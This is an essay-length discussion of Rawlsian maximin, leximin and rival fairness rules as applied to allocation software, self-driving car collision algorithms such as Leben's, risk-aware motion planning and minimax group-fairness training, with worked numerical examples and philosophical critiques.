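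Scaling can also let a change in one option alter the ranking of two others, as Hall and colleagues demonstrate with two people and three options. Option x costs them 2 and 4, option y costs them 4 and 2, and option z costs each of them 3. Dividing each person's costs by their range leaves x and y tied. If the costs of z change to 1 and 8, x beats y. The second person prefers y, but the range of their costs has grown from 2 to 6, so that preference counts for less. An applicant who rates an option as dreadful when it has no chance of being chosen could therefore lose influence over the choice among the others.

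Measuring welfare in money does not always make it comparable between people either. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines utilities as comparable when they can all be expressed in a common unit, and shows that some standard money measures of welfare fail this test even when they value everything at the same prices. In one example, the money totals are about −1.55 for option A and −1.31 for option B, which reverses the ranking given by properly comparable utilities.

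Some relevant facts are not about welfare. Baccelli notes, for example, that welfare scores exclude information about rights. A system that follows Rawls' full theory needs that information separately to apply his first principle.

### A veil over the chooser is not a veil over the system

Cerbone (2021), in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, suggests that algorithms operate behind a veil of ignorance because they have no self to be concerned about, but acknowledges that this is not self-evident. The suggestion confuses choosing a principle with applying it. Rawls' veil covers only the people who choose the principle. Whoever applies it must identify the least advantaged, which requires facts about class, health and abilities that the choosers lacked. Software may have no interests of its own, but it can still favour one group if its data are biased towards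 that group.

A rule of equal shares requires little more than the number of applicants, while "worst off first" requires their diagnoses, their incomes and who lives with them. To judge the third applicant's situation, the software also needs data on his daughter's job, although she never asked the town for anything. The European Union's data protection law limits personal data to what is "necessary in relation to the purposes" for which an organisation processes it. Giving priority to the worst off makes more data necessary, so the choice of moral rule affects how much the town may collect.

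The town might be able to learn about its residents without asking them. In *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023) cite a review of 327 studies, which found that people's digital traces reliably reveal their location, political attitudes and sexual preferences. Some platforms can even predict personal facts about people who have never used them. Hertwig and colleagues propose "inference minimization", which would limit what a system may infer about people as well as what it may collect. Anyone who ranks liberty above the difference principle, as Rawls did, may have to accept a rougher estimate of who is worst off.

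### What blinding can and cannot do

Hiding facts about the people a decision affects is a much older practice than machine ethics. Hertwig and colleagues treat it as a form of deliberate ignorance, which means choosing not to seek available information. After German reunification, more than two million people applied to see the files that the East German state had kept on its citizens, but probably most of the people with files did not. Some of them, including the novelist Günter Grass, did not want to judge an informer unfairly without knowing whether the state had coerced that person. Institutions also withhold facts from the people making decisions. Hertwig and colleagues say that auditioning players behind a screen has led orchestras to hire more women. American courts generally keep a defendant's criminal record out of the decision on guilt but give it great weight at sentencing.

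Blinding works well in these cases because the hidden fact should have no bearing on the decision and little else reveals it. It can work for machines too. Researchers reduced gender bias in a medical classifier by removing gendered language from clinical notes, without making the classifier less accurate.

But other data can often stand in for information hidden from a machine. A widely used American algorithm selected patients for programmes offering more intensive care without using their race. It measured health by past spending on a patient's care. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system had spent less on them, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. Hiding race did not prevent this, because the bias was in the measure of need. The town would make the same mistake if it estimated need from the hours of help people had received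 in the past.

Sometimes the hidden fact is necessary for an accurate decision. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that ignores gender tends to overestimate the danger women pose. Hertwig and colleagues report an argument that courts could detain fewer people, especially women, without reducing public safety if they considered gender. They conclude that nobody should assume a blinded algorithm is unbiased without testing it where it will be used. But an auditor needs to know people's race to test for racial bias, so the town may have to keep racial data that it hides from the software.

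Deleting such attributes also falls short of Rawls' idea of fair opportunity. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, classify this approach as formal equality of opportunity, which means judging everyone only by relevant qualifications. They illustrate its limits with the philosopher Bernard Williams' example of a society where any child may compete to become a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. Rawls' version requires that people with the same talents and motivation have the same chances, so a system that tried to honour it would need some knowledge of people's talents and motivation, and of what had held them back. Even with that knowledge, the system would usually be making its decision too late to change anyone's upbringing.

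Hertwig and colleagues also suggest asking the public which facts a system should ignore. When researchers asked people how a platform should deal with harmful misinformation, their answers depended on how much damage a post did and whether the account had offended before. The account's politics and follower count hardly mattered. Surveying people's preferences is a sensible way to decide what to hide from a system, but it falls well short of Rawls' veil or Habermas' discourse.

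### Benhabib: are two cases alike?

Seyla Benhabib, a philosopher in Habermas' tradition, thinks the veil hides too much even from the people who choose the principles. She distinguishes two ways of regarding another person, which *Interactive Universalism, the Concrete Other, and Discourse Ethics* (Abbott, 2023) explains for sociologists. We can see someone as a generalised other, who has the same rights as us, a sense of justice and some idea of a good life, or as a concrete other, an individual with a particular history, needs and limits. The veil hides these particulars, so the people behind it can see others only as generalised others.

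Most theories of justice hold that we should treat like cases alike, which requires knowing which cases are alike. Benhabib objects that the veil removes the facts we would need to judge this. For example, two applicants may each have a daughter next door. One daughter is glad to help, while the other left home at sixteen to get away from her father. The two cases would look the same on a form that records only whether a relative lives nearby. Benhabib's own example is a family dispute, where the people involved may disagree about what is going on as well as about principles. One of them sees a lack of generosity where another sees a right not to help.

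A Rawlsian can reply that the parties choose principles for institutions and do not judge family quarrels. Rawls also lifted the veil in stages, so that judges and administrators who apply the rules to particular people know all the relevant facts. So a Rawlsian need not ignore the difference between the daughters. But someone still has to decide which facts are relevant and put them on the form, and people who have never lived with such a family may not think to ask.

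Benhabib (1992), in *Situating the Self*, defends what she calls interactive universalism, which keeps general rules and equal respect for everyone but works out what that respect requires through exchange between people who differ. Her criticism of theories that "legislate" from an ideal standpoint covers Habermas' ideal conditions for speech as well as Rawls' original position. The obvious lesson for the town is to let applicants describe their circumstances in their own words and challenge the categories on the form.

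Abbott argues that Benhabib's alternative ranks a modern, Western habit of questioning norms above other moral traditions. *Os impasses da reversibilidade de perspectivas* (2024), a Brazilian article on reversing perspectives, takes up criticisms by the political theorist Iris Marion Young. It argues that Benhabib's theory requires people to imagine dialogues from one another's point of view, which may be impossible and even undesirable. This worry is stronger for a machine that simulates the dialogue on everyone's behalf.

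### Mills: starting from an ideal society

In a 2005 essay, the philosopher Charles Mills criticised such theories as "ideal theory", by which he meant moral and political theory that starts from idealised models of people and institutions and gives little attention to the actual ones. Estrada (2020), in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, quotes his complaint that such models "abstract away from relations of structural domination, exploitation, coercion, and oppression". Mills thought these models appeal most to privileged people, whose lives come closest to the ideal.

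Estrada, following work by Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton, extends the complaint to research on fair algorithms, which has produced many definitions of fairness but little guidance for unjust circumstances. He suggests that researchers from different disciplines easily agree that fairness is good but find it much harder to agree on what it requires in real cases. He does not measure how common this problem is, but the American health algorithm is a good example. It used past spending to measure need, which would have been reasonable in a society where everyone had equal access to care.

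Rawls argued in his defence that we need an account of a just society to know which injustices are most serious and what to aim for in removing them. That is a fair point, but knowing the aim is not enough for the town to work out how to correct records that past discrimination has distorted. Mills later used the veil himself, having the parties choose principles for a society they know has a history of racial oppression. They would probably ask for remedies as well as rules for sharing. A designer can likewise ask what people would want from the software if they might turn out to be someone whose needs the town had failed to record.

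### Those who cannot speak

Some affected people cannot describe their circumstances to anyone. A child of ten may be doing much of the caring for a disabled parent, and the parent's application may never mention it. Rawls thought that anyone acting for people who cannot decide for themselves should be guided by what those people would want if they could reason about it, and should fall back on primary goods when little is known about their aims. A designer can use this guidance. Under discourse ethics, an adult can argue on the child's behalf, but the child is entitled to dispute what the adult said once old enough to do so, which is possible only if the decision can be reopened.

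A computer that controls the ventilation in a chicken shed affects the chickens more than anyone else, but they will never be able to join an argument about how it should work. A rule that sums welfare can include them, at least in principle, though comparing a hen's discomfort with a farmer's profit is harder than comparing two people's welfare. Rawls thought cruelty to animals was wrong but left them outside his theory of justice because they lack a sense of justice. Habermas faces a similar difficulty, since an animal can neither raise a validity claim nor answer one. Scanlon considered letting a trustee object on an animal's behalf. This may be the easiest of these ideas to build into a design process, although it leaves open who should appoint the trustee.

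A decision may also affect how many people will exist, which raises a further problem. Suppose one possible future has 100 people with a welfare of 50 each, and another has 6,000 people with a welfare of 1 each. Judged by total welfare, the second is better, by 6,000 to 5,000, although the lives in it are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion. The average-utility rule avoids it, but by that rule, adding someone with a welfare of 49 to the first future makes that future worse.

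Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up. If the critical level is 5, the first future scores 4,500 and the second −24,000. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this rule needs more information than any of those discussed above. Multiplying every welfare score by 100 should only change the unit, but if the critical level stays at 5, the second future now scores higher, at 570,000 to 499,500. To keep the critical level in the right place, someone has to describe an actual life at that level.

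Rawls' parties have a reason to consider every generation, since the veil hides which one they belong to. Habermas' participants can only guess what later generations would accept. Predictions about living people's views also go wrong, but living people can point out the mistakes.

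## A Rawlsian rule for self-driving cars in unavoidable collisions

A car about to crash cannot consult the people at risk, so someone has to choose its rule beforehand. The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a Rawlsian rule in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). Under this rule, the car estimates each person's probability of survival for each possible action, then takes the action that a self-interested person would agree to in a fair bargaining position. Leben assumes that such a person would use maximin.

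### How the algorithm works

Suppose four pedestrians stumble out from behind a parked car, too close for a self-driving car to stop. It can brake and stay in its lane, hitting them, or swerve into a wall and probably kill its only passenger. The philosopher John Danaher works through this case in a summary of Leben's article, *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017).

The designer first defines the players, who are the affected parties at the scene, and the actions the car could take. The car then needs a probability of survival for every player under every action, which it could estimate from records of past accidents. With Danaher's invented figures, the choice looks like this:

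| Action | Passenger | Each of the four pedestrians | Worst value | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.97 |

The algorithm finds the worst value for each action and selects the action whose worst value is highest. Here it brakes, because the worst value is 0.05 for braking and 0.01 for swerving. On average, braking kills nearly three more people than swerving would.

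Swapping the two low figures gives a pedestrian a 0.01 chance of surviving the car and the passenger a 0.05 chance of surviving the wall, and the algorithm now swerves. Yet the expected number of survivors hardly changes (1.03 for braking and 4.01 for swerving), and a car that maximised it would swerve in both cases. The number of pedestrians makes no difference to Leben's rule, so with the original figures the car would still brake if there were forty of them.

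When two actions have the same worst value, the algorithm ignores, or "masks", that value and compares the rest. If repeating this never breaks the tie, it chooses between the actions at random. Danaher points out that Leben, not Rawls, introduced both steps. Rawls did adopt a similar rule, leximin, for the difference principle, but leximin sets aside one copy of the tied value at a time, whereas Leben originally masked every copy.

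The difference can determine who dies. Suppose that anyone involved in the collision, inside the car or outside it, has a 0.01 chance of survival. Masking every 0.01 leaves one passenger at 0.99 if the car brakes and four pedestrians at 0.99 if it swerves. These values also tie, and masking them leaves nothing to compare, so the car in effect chooses at random between killing one person and killing four.

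Leben (2019) replaced this method with leximin in *Ethics for Robots*. Leximin removes a single 0.01 from each side, which leaves another 0.01 among the pedestrians, so the car swerves. Leben changed his mind because the old method was indifferent between outcomes such as (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2), although the first is better for one person and worse for no one. He still thinks Rawls would have masked every tie, which is hard to reconcile with Rawls' own use of leximin.

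Leximin removes the coin toss but still lets a tiny difference decide the outcome. If everyone involved has a 0.01 chance of surviving when the car doesn't protect them, the car protects the four pedestrians. If the pedestrians' chance rises to 0.011, it protects the passenger instead.

### What the veil has to hide

Whether a self-interested person would accept this rule depends on what she knows. Suppose she sees the table and assumes she is equally likely to be any of the five people. Her chance of survival is then about 0.24 if the car brakes (1.19 divided by 5) and about 0.79 if it swerves, so she would choose swerving.

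This is Harsanyi's argument with survival in place of utility, and it is harder to resist than the original. In the home-help example, the policies offered different amounts of a good, so a very cautious person could turn down the higher average. In this crash she either lives or dies, so even the most cautious person wants the better chance of living.

Leben accepts that a self-interested person should maximise expected value, but his veil is "thick" enough to hide how many people are in each position, which she would need to know to do so. She knows that somebody would have a 0.05 chance of survival if the car braked and that somebody would have a 0.01 chance if it swerved. Because she cannot work out her own chances, Leben expects her to choose cautiously.

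Leben argues that the veil should hide the number of people, even though the car has counted the pedestrians and knowing that there are four does not tell anyone whether she is one of them. He reasons that the veil should make everyone's interests identical. A person can discount the possibility of having a disability if she knows that only one person in fifty has one, but not if she has no idea of the proportion.

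But leximin does depend on the number of people, since it can favour four people over one only if the four are counted. Leben admits that numbers matter, but only when the individual losses are equal. He borrows Scanlon's idea that people have a complaint if a rule ignores their outcome by lumping it together with other people's. That complaint is fair, but three of the four pedestrians with a 0.05 chance could make it too, because the car would have done exactly the same thing if there had been only one pedestrian.

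Another objection is that the figures are only probabilities of survival. Survival is clearly a primary good, but a probability of survival is a gamble on one. If the car could foresee exactly who would live, each person would score 1 or 0, and leximin would select whichever action killed fewer people. With the chances in the table, that would almost always be swerving. So under this rule the car brakes when it has only estimates, although its designers can be nearly certain that the same rule would make it swerve if it knew who would live. It is hard to see why someone choosing behind the veil would want that.

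Leben also argues for maximin without relying on the veil. He thinks morality evolved to solve problems of cooperation, in which self-interested people could all gain by working together but each is tempted to cheat. He argues that maximin, in its leximin form, produces cooperation in all such games, while utilitarianism fails to in some. This may be a good reason to use maximin where people can cooperate. But in the crash, the passenger and the pedestrians have nothing to gain from each other, so Leben needs a further reason to extend the rule to them.

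### Age, injury, helmets and fault

The algorithm does not account for how much longer each person could expect to live. Danaher reports Leben's reply that a designer could include quality-adjusted life years, a measure hospitals use that combines how long patients are likely to live with how healthy they will be. The car would then need everybody's medical details. Danaher imagines people having to carry devices that broadcast these details, which would considerably reduce their privacy.

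Life years also interact oddly with maximin. Suppose the car must hit either a young woman with 30 such years left or an old man with 5, and being hit lowers a person's chance of survival from 0.99 to 0.1. Multiplying chances by years gives these values:

| The car hits | Value for the woman | Value for the man | Worst value | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 3 | 4.95 | 3 | 26.7 |
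| The man | 29.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.45 |

Under maximin, the car hits the woman, because the lowest payoff is 3 if it hits her and 0.5 if it hits the old man. The weighting was supposed to favour people with more life ahead of them, but it protects the old man by making him the worst-off person. To get the intended result, the car has to compare losses instead.

Leben does compare losses in his book, but for a different reason. In one example, one person has 90 units of health and five others have 5 each. One action would leave everyone with 30, and another would leave the healthy person with 99 and the others with 10. Judged by final health, the equal outcome has the better minimum. Leben prefers the second action because nobody loses by it, whereas the first would take 60 units from the healthy person. He thinks it is wrong to make one person worse off to benefit others.

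This is a large departure from Rawls, whose difference principle compares how well off people are, whatever they had before. In most crashes the change makes no difference, because everyone at the scene had been likely to survive the next few minutes. But a car that weighted survival by life years would hit different people depending on which comparison its designers had chosen. Leben thinks one can justify this weighting from the original position, but he expects public outrage and worries that it comes close to ranking people by their social value.

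Using only the chance of survival also leaves out injuries. Suppose one action gives everyone a 0.98 chance of survival but leaves three people paralysed, while another gives one person a 0.97 chance and injures nobody who survives. The algorithm chooses the first action because its lowest chance of survival is higher. Leben uses the probability of death as a stand-in for the severity of all injuries, mainly because good data on fatal crashes exist, and says he is willing to revise this.

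The most familiar complaint concerns motorcycle helmets. If a car has to hit one of two riders and only one wears a helmet, the algorithm hits that rider, who has a better chance of surviving. Jesse Kirkpatrick argued in *Slate* in 2016 that this would penalise people for being responsible and encourage them to ride without helmets. Safer car design could likewise put passengers at greater risk. In the case of the four pedestrians, suppose better airbags raise the passenger's chance of surviving a crash into the wall from 0.01 to 0.06. That exceeds the pedestrians' 0.05, so the car swerves, and the passenger's chance of surviving the whole incident falls from 0.99 to 0.06.

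Leben calls the worry about incentives "just silly" because crashes that force a car to choose whom to hit are so rare that anyone who gave up a helmet to avoid being hit would face far more danger in ordinary accidents. This seems right, and it applies to airbags too. His answer to the charge of unfairness is weaker. He says that the car does not aim at anybody, since its purpose is only to raise the lowest chance of survival. He also says that if leximin is the best rule from the original position, it is fair by definition. But the rider's complaint is about who bears the burden of the rule, which does not depend on the car's purpose. And a person behind the veil would want to consider that complaint before deciding that leximin was best.

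The calculation also leaves out fault. The pedestrians stepped into the road and the passenger did nothing wrong, but only each person's chance of survival counts. A person behind the veil might want the rule to give some weight to fault, since she could turn out to be a careful cyclist endangered by someone else's recklessness, but she might equally turn out to be a child who ran after a ball. Even if she chose such a rule, it would be hard to distinguish recklessness from bad luck in half a second using a car's cameras.

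The result in the original case remains hard to accept, because the car lets nearly three more people die. According to Danaher, Leben replies that the result seems less strange from behind a thick veil, and that any moral rule will have counterintuitive results if a car follows it consistently. The first reply persuades only people who already accept the thick veil. The second is true, but some rules have worse results than others.

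### From survival chances to simulated crashes

A working car would have to calculate the chances itself. Leben proposes a harm value between 0 and 1 for each person, based on how fast and at what angle two objects will meet, and on how well a vehicle protects the person. The person's age and size also count, and the car uses averages when it can't determine them. In his example, which uses a scale of 100, hitting a cyclist has a harm value of 10 for the car's passenger and 80 for the cyclist. A utilitarian car scores this path as 90, a Rawlsian car as 80, and a selfish car as 10. If the only alternative were a wall with a harm value of 85 for the passenger, the utilitarian car would hit the wall and the other two would hit the cyclist.

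Leben predicted that utilitarian cars would have fewer collisions in total and Rawlsian cars might have fewer fatal ones, and suggested testing this over millions of simulated encounters. De Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020) ran a much smaller simulation in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*. Their simulated car drives by ordinary rules until every available action would lead to a collision, and only then applies a moral policy. They measure harm by multiplying the change in a person's velocity on impact by a number for that person's physical vulnerability. Because a manoeuvre may not go as planned, the car averages the harm over the possible results.

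In the test, two pedestrians walk into the road and the car moves into the opposite lane to avoid them. The researchers then place another vehicle directly in its path. They compared three policies, all of which hit a pedestrian:

| Policy | What it minimises | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Contractarian | The largest expected harm, starting from the most equal option and without increasing anyone else's harm | 4 m/s |
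| Utilitarian | The sum of expected harms | 3.1 m/s |
| Egalitarian | The sum of expected harms, each weighted by its variance | 4.5 m/s |

The contractarian policy is closer to Rawls than Leben's algorithm in one respect, because it starts from equality and departs from it only to help whoever would suffer most. But it did worse by that standard than the utilitarian policy. Its action had a largest expected harm of 4.38, compared with 3.90 for the utilitarian action, and endangered both pedestrians instead of one.

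The way the car looks ahead probably explains this. The harm of an action includes any later collision it leads to, which depends on what the policy would do next. Braking while steering hard to one side had a largest expected harm of 6.94 under the contractarian policy but only 3.90 under the utilitarian policy. A rule that protects the worst-off at each step may therefore fail to protect them over the whole sequence.

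One slow-speed scenario is not enough to show which policy is better. De Moura and colleagues also treated everybody as equally vulnerable, including pedestrians and people inside cars, because data on fatal crashes did not distinguish between road users at such low speeds. The method was far too slow for a real emergency. In one of the test runs without a dilemma, looking one step further ahead increased the total calculation time from about one minute to more than thirteen.

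Several of the same researchers took a different approach in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020). Their "ethical valence theory" gives each road user a claim on the car, which is stronger the more severely a collision would injure them. Each road user also has a valence, which represents how acceptable the public would find it to put that person first. A "moral profile" then determines how the car balances its passengers against everyone else. The researchers offer the theory as a way to explore such settings and do not recommend any one of them.

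The theory draws partly on Scanlon's contractualism. It does not let the car add up several people's claims to outweigh one person's stronger claim. But Scanlon's test is whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, and the car does not apply that test. As Evans and colleagues acknowledge, its designers have to apply it before they choose a profile, and the profile they choose may or may not pass.

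In their example, a car carrying three people can hit an oncoming car, a pedestrian under 18, or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence. "Risk-averse altruism" protects the person with the highest valence unless doing so puts the passengers at severe risk. "Threshold egoism" protects the passengers unless doing so puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
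|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, the altruistic car runs over the young pedestrian and the egoistic car hits the wall, because each profile stops protecting the side it normally favors once the risk to the other side becomes severe. Someone who chose a profile by its name could badly misjudge what it does.

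Under maximin, the car would also hit the pedestrian at the higher speed. Evans and colleagues calculate that the largest expected harm is 12.57 if the car hits the pedestrian and 12.64 if it hits the wall. They estimate the forces by treating each road user as a point mass, so a gap of 0.07 has no physical meaning. Maximin compares only the worst figure for each option, and here a small error in either one could reverse the choice. The same error would matter little to a rule that adds up harms, unless the totals were also close.

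The valences are even harder to defend as contractualism. The example ranks young pedestrians above old ones, and both above other adults, based on surveys of whom people in Western societies would rather save. An adult ranked last could reasonably object that other people's preferences do not make her life less worth protecting. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took a similar view and ruled out distinctions by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Evans and colleagues mention this restriction and suggest that designers could distinguish types of road user, such as cyclists and pedestrians, by their vulnerability.

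A car can also learn a Rawlsian rule from experience. Qian, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error how much reward each action is likely to bring. They built the priorities of a Rawlsian rule into the reward, made the network revisit accidents more often during training, and fed it images from a camera at the front of a simulated car. The network made more stable and more interpretable decisions than an ordinary deep Q-network, and most people in a survey accepted its final decision.

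That comparison doesn't show whether maximin is better than a utilitarian rule, since Qian and colleagues compared their network with the conventional algorithm. Approving of a decision is also different from choosing the rule behind a veil of ignorance. Training also makes the rule harder to check. Leben's algorithm always selects the action with the highest worst-case value it has calculated, but a network that has learned from rewards may behave differently in a crash unlike those it trained on.

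### Spreading small risks

Leben argued that self-driving cars need moral rules for crashes, although engineers often told him that good cars would avoid such situations. He noted that people in the United States drove about 3 trillion miles in 2014 and had around 30,000 fatal crashes, so cars ten times safer would still have about 3,000 a year. He also argued that a car makes moral choices long before a crash becomes unavoidable. Moving slightly closer to a wall than to a bus hardly matters on a single journey, but over billions of journeys it changes who gets hurt.

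*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) starts from these ordinary choices. It is a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Munich, and Leben was one of its examiners. In its example, a car drives between a truck and a cyclist. Moving towards the cyclist puts the cyclist in more danger, and moving towards the truck endangers the car's own passengers more. The car has to choose a position even though there will probably be no collision.

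The Munich planner estimates the probability and harm of a collision on each of many possible paths. It then scores each path on the overall risk, how unequally the path distributes that risk, the risk to whoever is worst off, and who is responsible for the danger. Maximin is therefore one of several separately weighted terms, and the planner also accounts for responsibility, which Leben's algorithm ignored.

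Some invented numbers show how much the weights matter. Suppose the car can pass the truck and the cyclist in two positions, with these risks of death per billion manoeuvres:

| Position | Passenger | Cyclist | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the cyclist | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Closer to the truck | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 |

A car that minimised total risk would move towards the cyclist, and one that followed maximin would move towards the truck. A planner that minimises a weighted sum of total risk and the highest individual risk moves towards the truck only if the highest risk has more than twice the weight of the total. Such a planner can therefore slightly increase the risk to the person in most danger if that makes everyone else much safer. This avoids the most extreme results of maximin but gives up the absolute priority for the worst-off person that made maximin distinctive.

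Some compromise like this is unavoidable once the rule covers ordinary driving. Any journey puts someone at slightly more risk than leaving the car parked, so a car that only minimised the highest risk would never set off. The Munich planner also factors in mobility and comfort, and sets a maximum acceptable risk. Leben faces the same problem in his book, where he pictures the car as a marble on a rubber sheet. The destination is a dip, and each obstacle is a bump whose height depends on the harm to the worst-off person. The marble rolls towards the dip and around the bumps, but if the dip is deep enough, it can roll over a bump. Leben accepts that a strong enough goal could sometimes override the moral rule.

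Someone then has to set the weights. Geisslinger derived them from an experiment on which principles people preferred, and tested the resulting planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Simulations can show how a given set of weights shifts risk between road users, but not whether the resulting distribution is fair. The participants were not behind a veil of ignorance, and Geisslinger cites research in which people agreed that cars should minimise overall risk but preferred a car that protected them. Manufacturers also have an incentive to put their customers first.

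Brändle and Schmidt apply another of Rawls' ideas, public reason, to driving rules. Public reason requires citizens to justify laws to each other in terms that people with different moral and religious views can share. They list Leben's algorithm among proposals that often rest on a single moral doctrine. On this approach, arguing that maximin follows from the original position would not be enough to justify making it law. Its supporters would also have to give reasons that a utilitarian or a religious believer could accept.

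Spreading risk also changes who counts as worst off. In Leben's crash, it is the person least likely to survive the collision. Over years of traffic, small differences in risk between single manoeuvres may roughly even out for someone who is sometimes a passenger and sometimes a pedestrian, but not for someone who cycles everywhere and never rides in a car. A planner could keep a cyclist's risk within limits each time a car overtakes her and still leave cyclists as the group in most danger. To apply the difference principle here, even by analogy, the designers would have to compare a year's risk for people who mostly cycle with a year's risk for people who mostly drive.

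## Protecting the worst-off group when a model is trained

A self-driving car applies its rule to the few people at one scene, while most AI systems learn from data about thousands of people. Developers usually train a model to minimise its average loss, a measure of how badly it does on each example. A small group contributes little to this average, so a model can serve the group badly and still have a low average loss. Developers can apply maximin by training the model to minimise the loss of the worst-off group instead.

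### Hibbard's minimum over persons

One early version concerned a machine far beyond anything that existed. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book first released in 2014, imagines an AI that learns a model of human society detailed enough to include every person. The AI shows possible futures to these simulated people, asks them to rate each future from 0 to 1, and acts to bring about the futures with the best ratings. If u_d(h) is person d's rating of future h, and there are n people, the obvious score for a future is the average:

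U(h) = (u₁(h) + u₂(h) + … + uₙ(h)) / n

Rawls offered his principles as an alternative to average utility, so Hibbard also writes down a Rawlsian score, which is the lowest rating that anyone gives:

U(h) = min over d of u_d(h)

Hibbard then decides against using the minimum rating, partly for political reasons, since even the most progressive societies don't help only their least contented members. The formula also has technical problems. If one inconsolable person rates every future 0, the minimum is 0 whatever the AI does, so the AI has no basis for choosing between futures. Under the average, that person would have no influence on the choice, because giving every future the same rating doesn't change how the futures rank.

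Death is a worse problem. Suppose three people rate a future 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, and the AI predicts that the first will die. If it counts a dead person's rating as 0, the minimum stays at 0 however the others rate the future. If it leaves the dead out of the calculation, the minimum rises from 0.1 to 0.6, so maximizing the minimum favors letting the least contented person die.

Hibbard settles on a compromise, the average of f(u_d(h)), where f rises more and more slowly as the rating increases. If f is the square root, raising one person's rating from 0.04 to 0.09 adds about three times as much to the average as raising another's from 0.64 to 0.69. This gives people with low ratings extra weight but not absolute priority, which puts Hibbard closer to Harsanyi's cautious chooser than to Rawls.

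### Minimising the largest group loss

Research on fair machine learning mostly applies maximin to groups, so that one person cannot block everything. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, set out the method in detail. If L(h(x), y) is the loss when model h predicts h(x) for someone whose true outcome is y, then the loss of a group k with n_k members is

ε_k(h) = (1/n_k) × the sum of L(h(x), y) over the members of k

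Ordinary training minimises the average over everybody, which counts each group in proportion to its size. Minimax training looks for the model

h* = argmin over h of [ max over k of ε_k(h) ]

This is maximin applied to losses, since the worst outcome is now the largest number. Suppose the town trains software to predict which applicants need home help. Group A makes up 80 per cent of applicants and group B 20 per cent, and there are two candidate models:

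| | Error for A | Error for B | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 25% | 9% | 25% |
| Model 2 | 12% | 15% | 12.6% | 15% |

Model 1 makes fewer mistakes on average, but the maximin rule selects model 2. Among 1,000 applicants, choosing model 2 results in 20 fewer mistakes in group B and 56 more in group A.

A developer rarely has a short list of models to compare, so the usual algorithm searches for the minimax model by retraining. Diana and colleagues describe it as a game between a learner and a regulator:

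1. The regulator gives each group a weight equal to its share of the data.
2. The learner finds the model with the lowest weighted loss.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × ε_k), where η is a step size, so groups with larger errors gain weight relative to the others.
4. The learner retrains with the new weights, and the two repeat these steps many times.

With only the two models above and a step size of 1, the learner begins with model 1, and B's weight relative to A's grows by about 22 per cent a round. Model 2 becomes the better choice once B has about 41 per cent of the total weight. By the seventh round B has about 45 per cent, and the learner chooses model 2 from then on. The finished system picks one round's model at random, so after 100 rounds it would use model 1 six per cent of the time and B's expected error would be 15.6 per cent.

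Diana and colleagues prove that with K groups, the largest group error comes within ε of the best possible after ln K / (2ε²) rounds. Getting within one percentage point takes about 3,500 rounds for two groups and 11,500 for ten. The proof assumes that the learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error in every round, which is realistic for linear regression but not for most classifiers.

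Large neural networks pose another difficulty because they can fit their training data perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, which leaves the method nothing to correct, although the model may still do badly on new members of some groups. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that the method worked when they prevented such a close fit by stopping training early or penalising large parameters. Accuracy for the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks.

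Minimax training differs from the more common aim of giving every group the same error rate. A developer could equalise the error rates in model 2 by adding mistakes for A until its error also reached 15 per cent, but this would help nobody in B. Diana and colleagues consider software that predicts which children are at risk of abuse. Most families in such data are disadvantaged, so making predictions worse for some of them would mostly harm people who are already badly off. Diana and colleagues also show that no group has a larger error under a minimax model than under any model that equalises errors.

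They also offer a softer version, which sets a maximum error for every group and minimises the average error within that limit. With a limit of 20 per cent, the town could use each model half the time, giving errors of 8.5 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B. The average would fall from 12.6 to 10.8 per cent. The limit is the same idea as Hare's floor, and someone again has to decide where to set it.

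### How the groups are drawn

Suppose an auditor finds that B consists of two halves, perhaps people who live alone and people who live with relatives. Under model 1, both halves have an error of 25 per cent. Under model 2, their errors are 4 and 26 per cent, which still average 15.

| | A (80%) | First half of B (10%) | Second half of B (10%) | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
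| Model 1 | 5% | 25% | 25% | 9% | 25% |
| Model 2 | 12% | 4% | 26% | 12.6% | 26% |

Maximin now selects model 1, although both models make the same predictions as before. Under maximin, one percentage point for the second half of B outweighs 21 points for the first half. Redrawing the groups doesn't change the average, because it is calculated without dividing people into groups.

In the extreme case, every applicant is a group of one. Each person's error is then 0 or 1, so any model that makes a mistake has a largest error of 1, and maximin ranks all such models equally. Leximin breaks the tie by counting how many people have an error of 1, so it selects the model with the fewest mistakes, as the average does. When a prediction is either right or wrong, maximin therefore differs from the average only because people are sorted into groups. Leben's car showed the same pattern, since it would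 usually have saved the greater number if its predictions of who would live had been certain.

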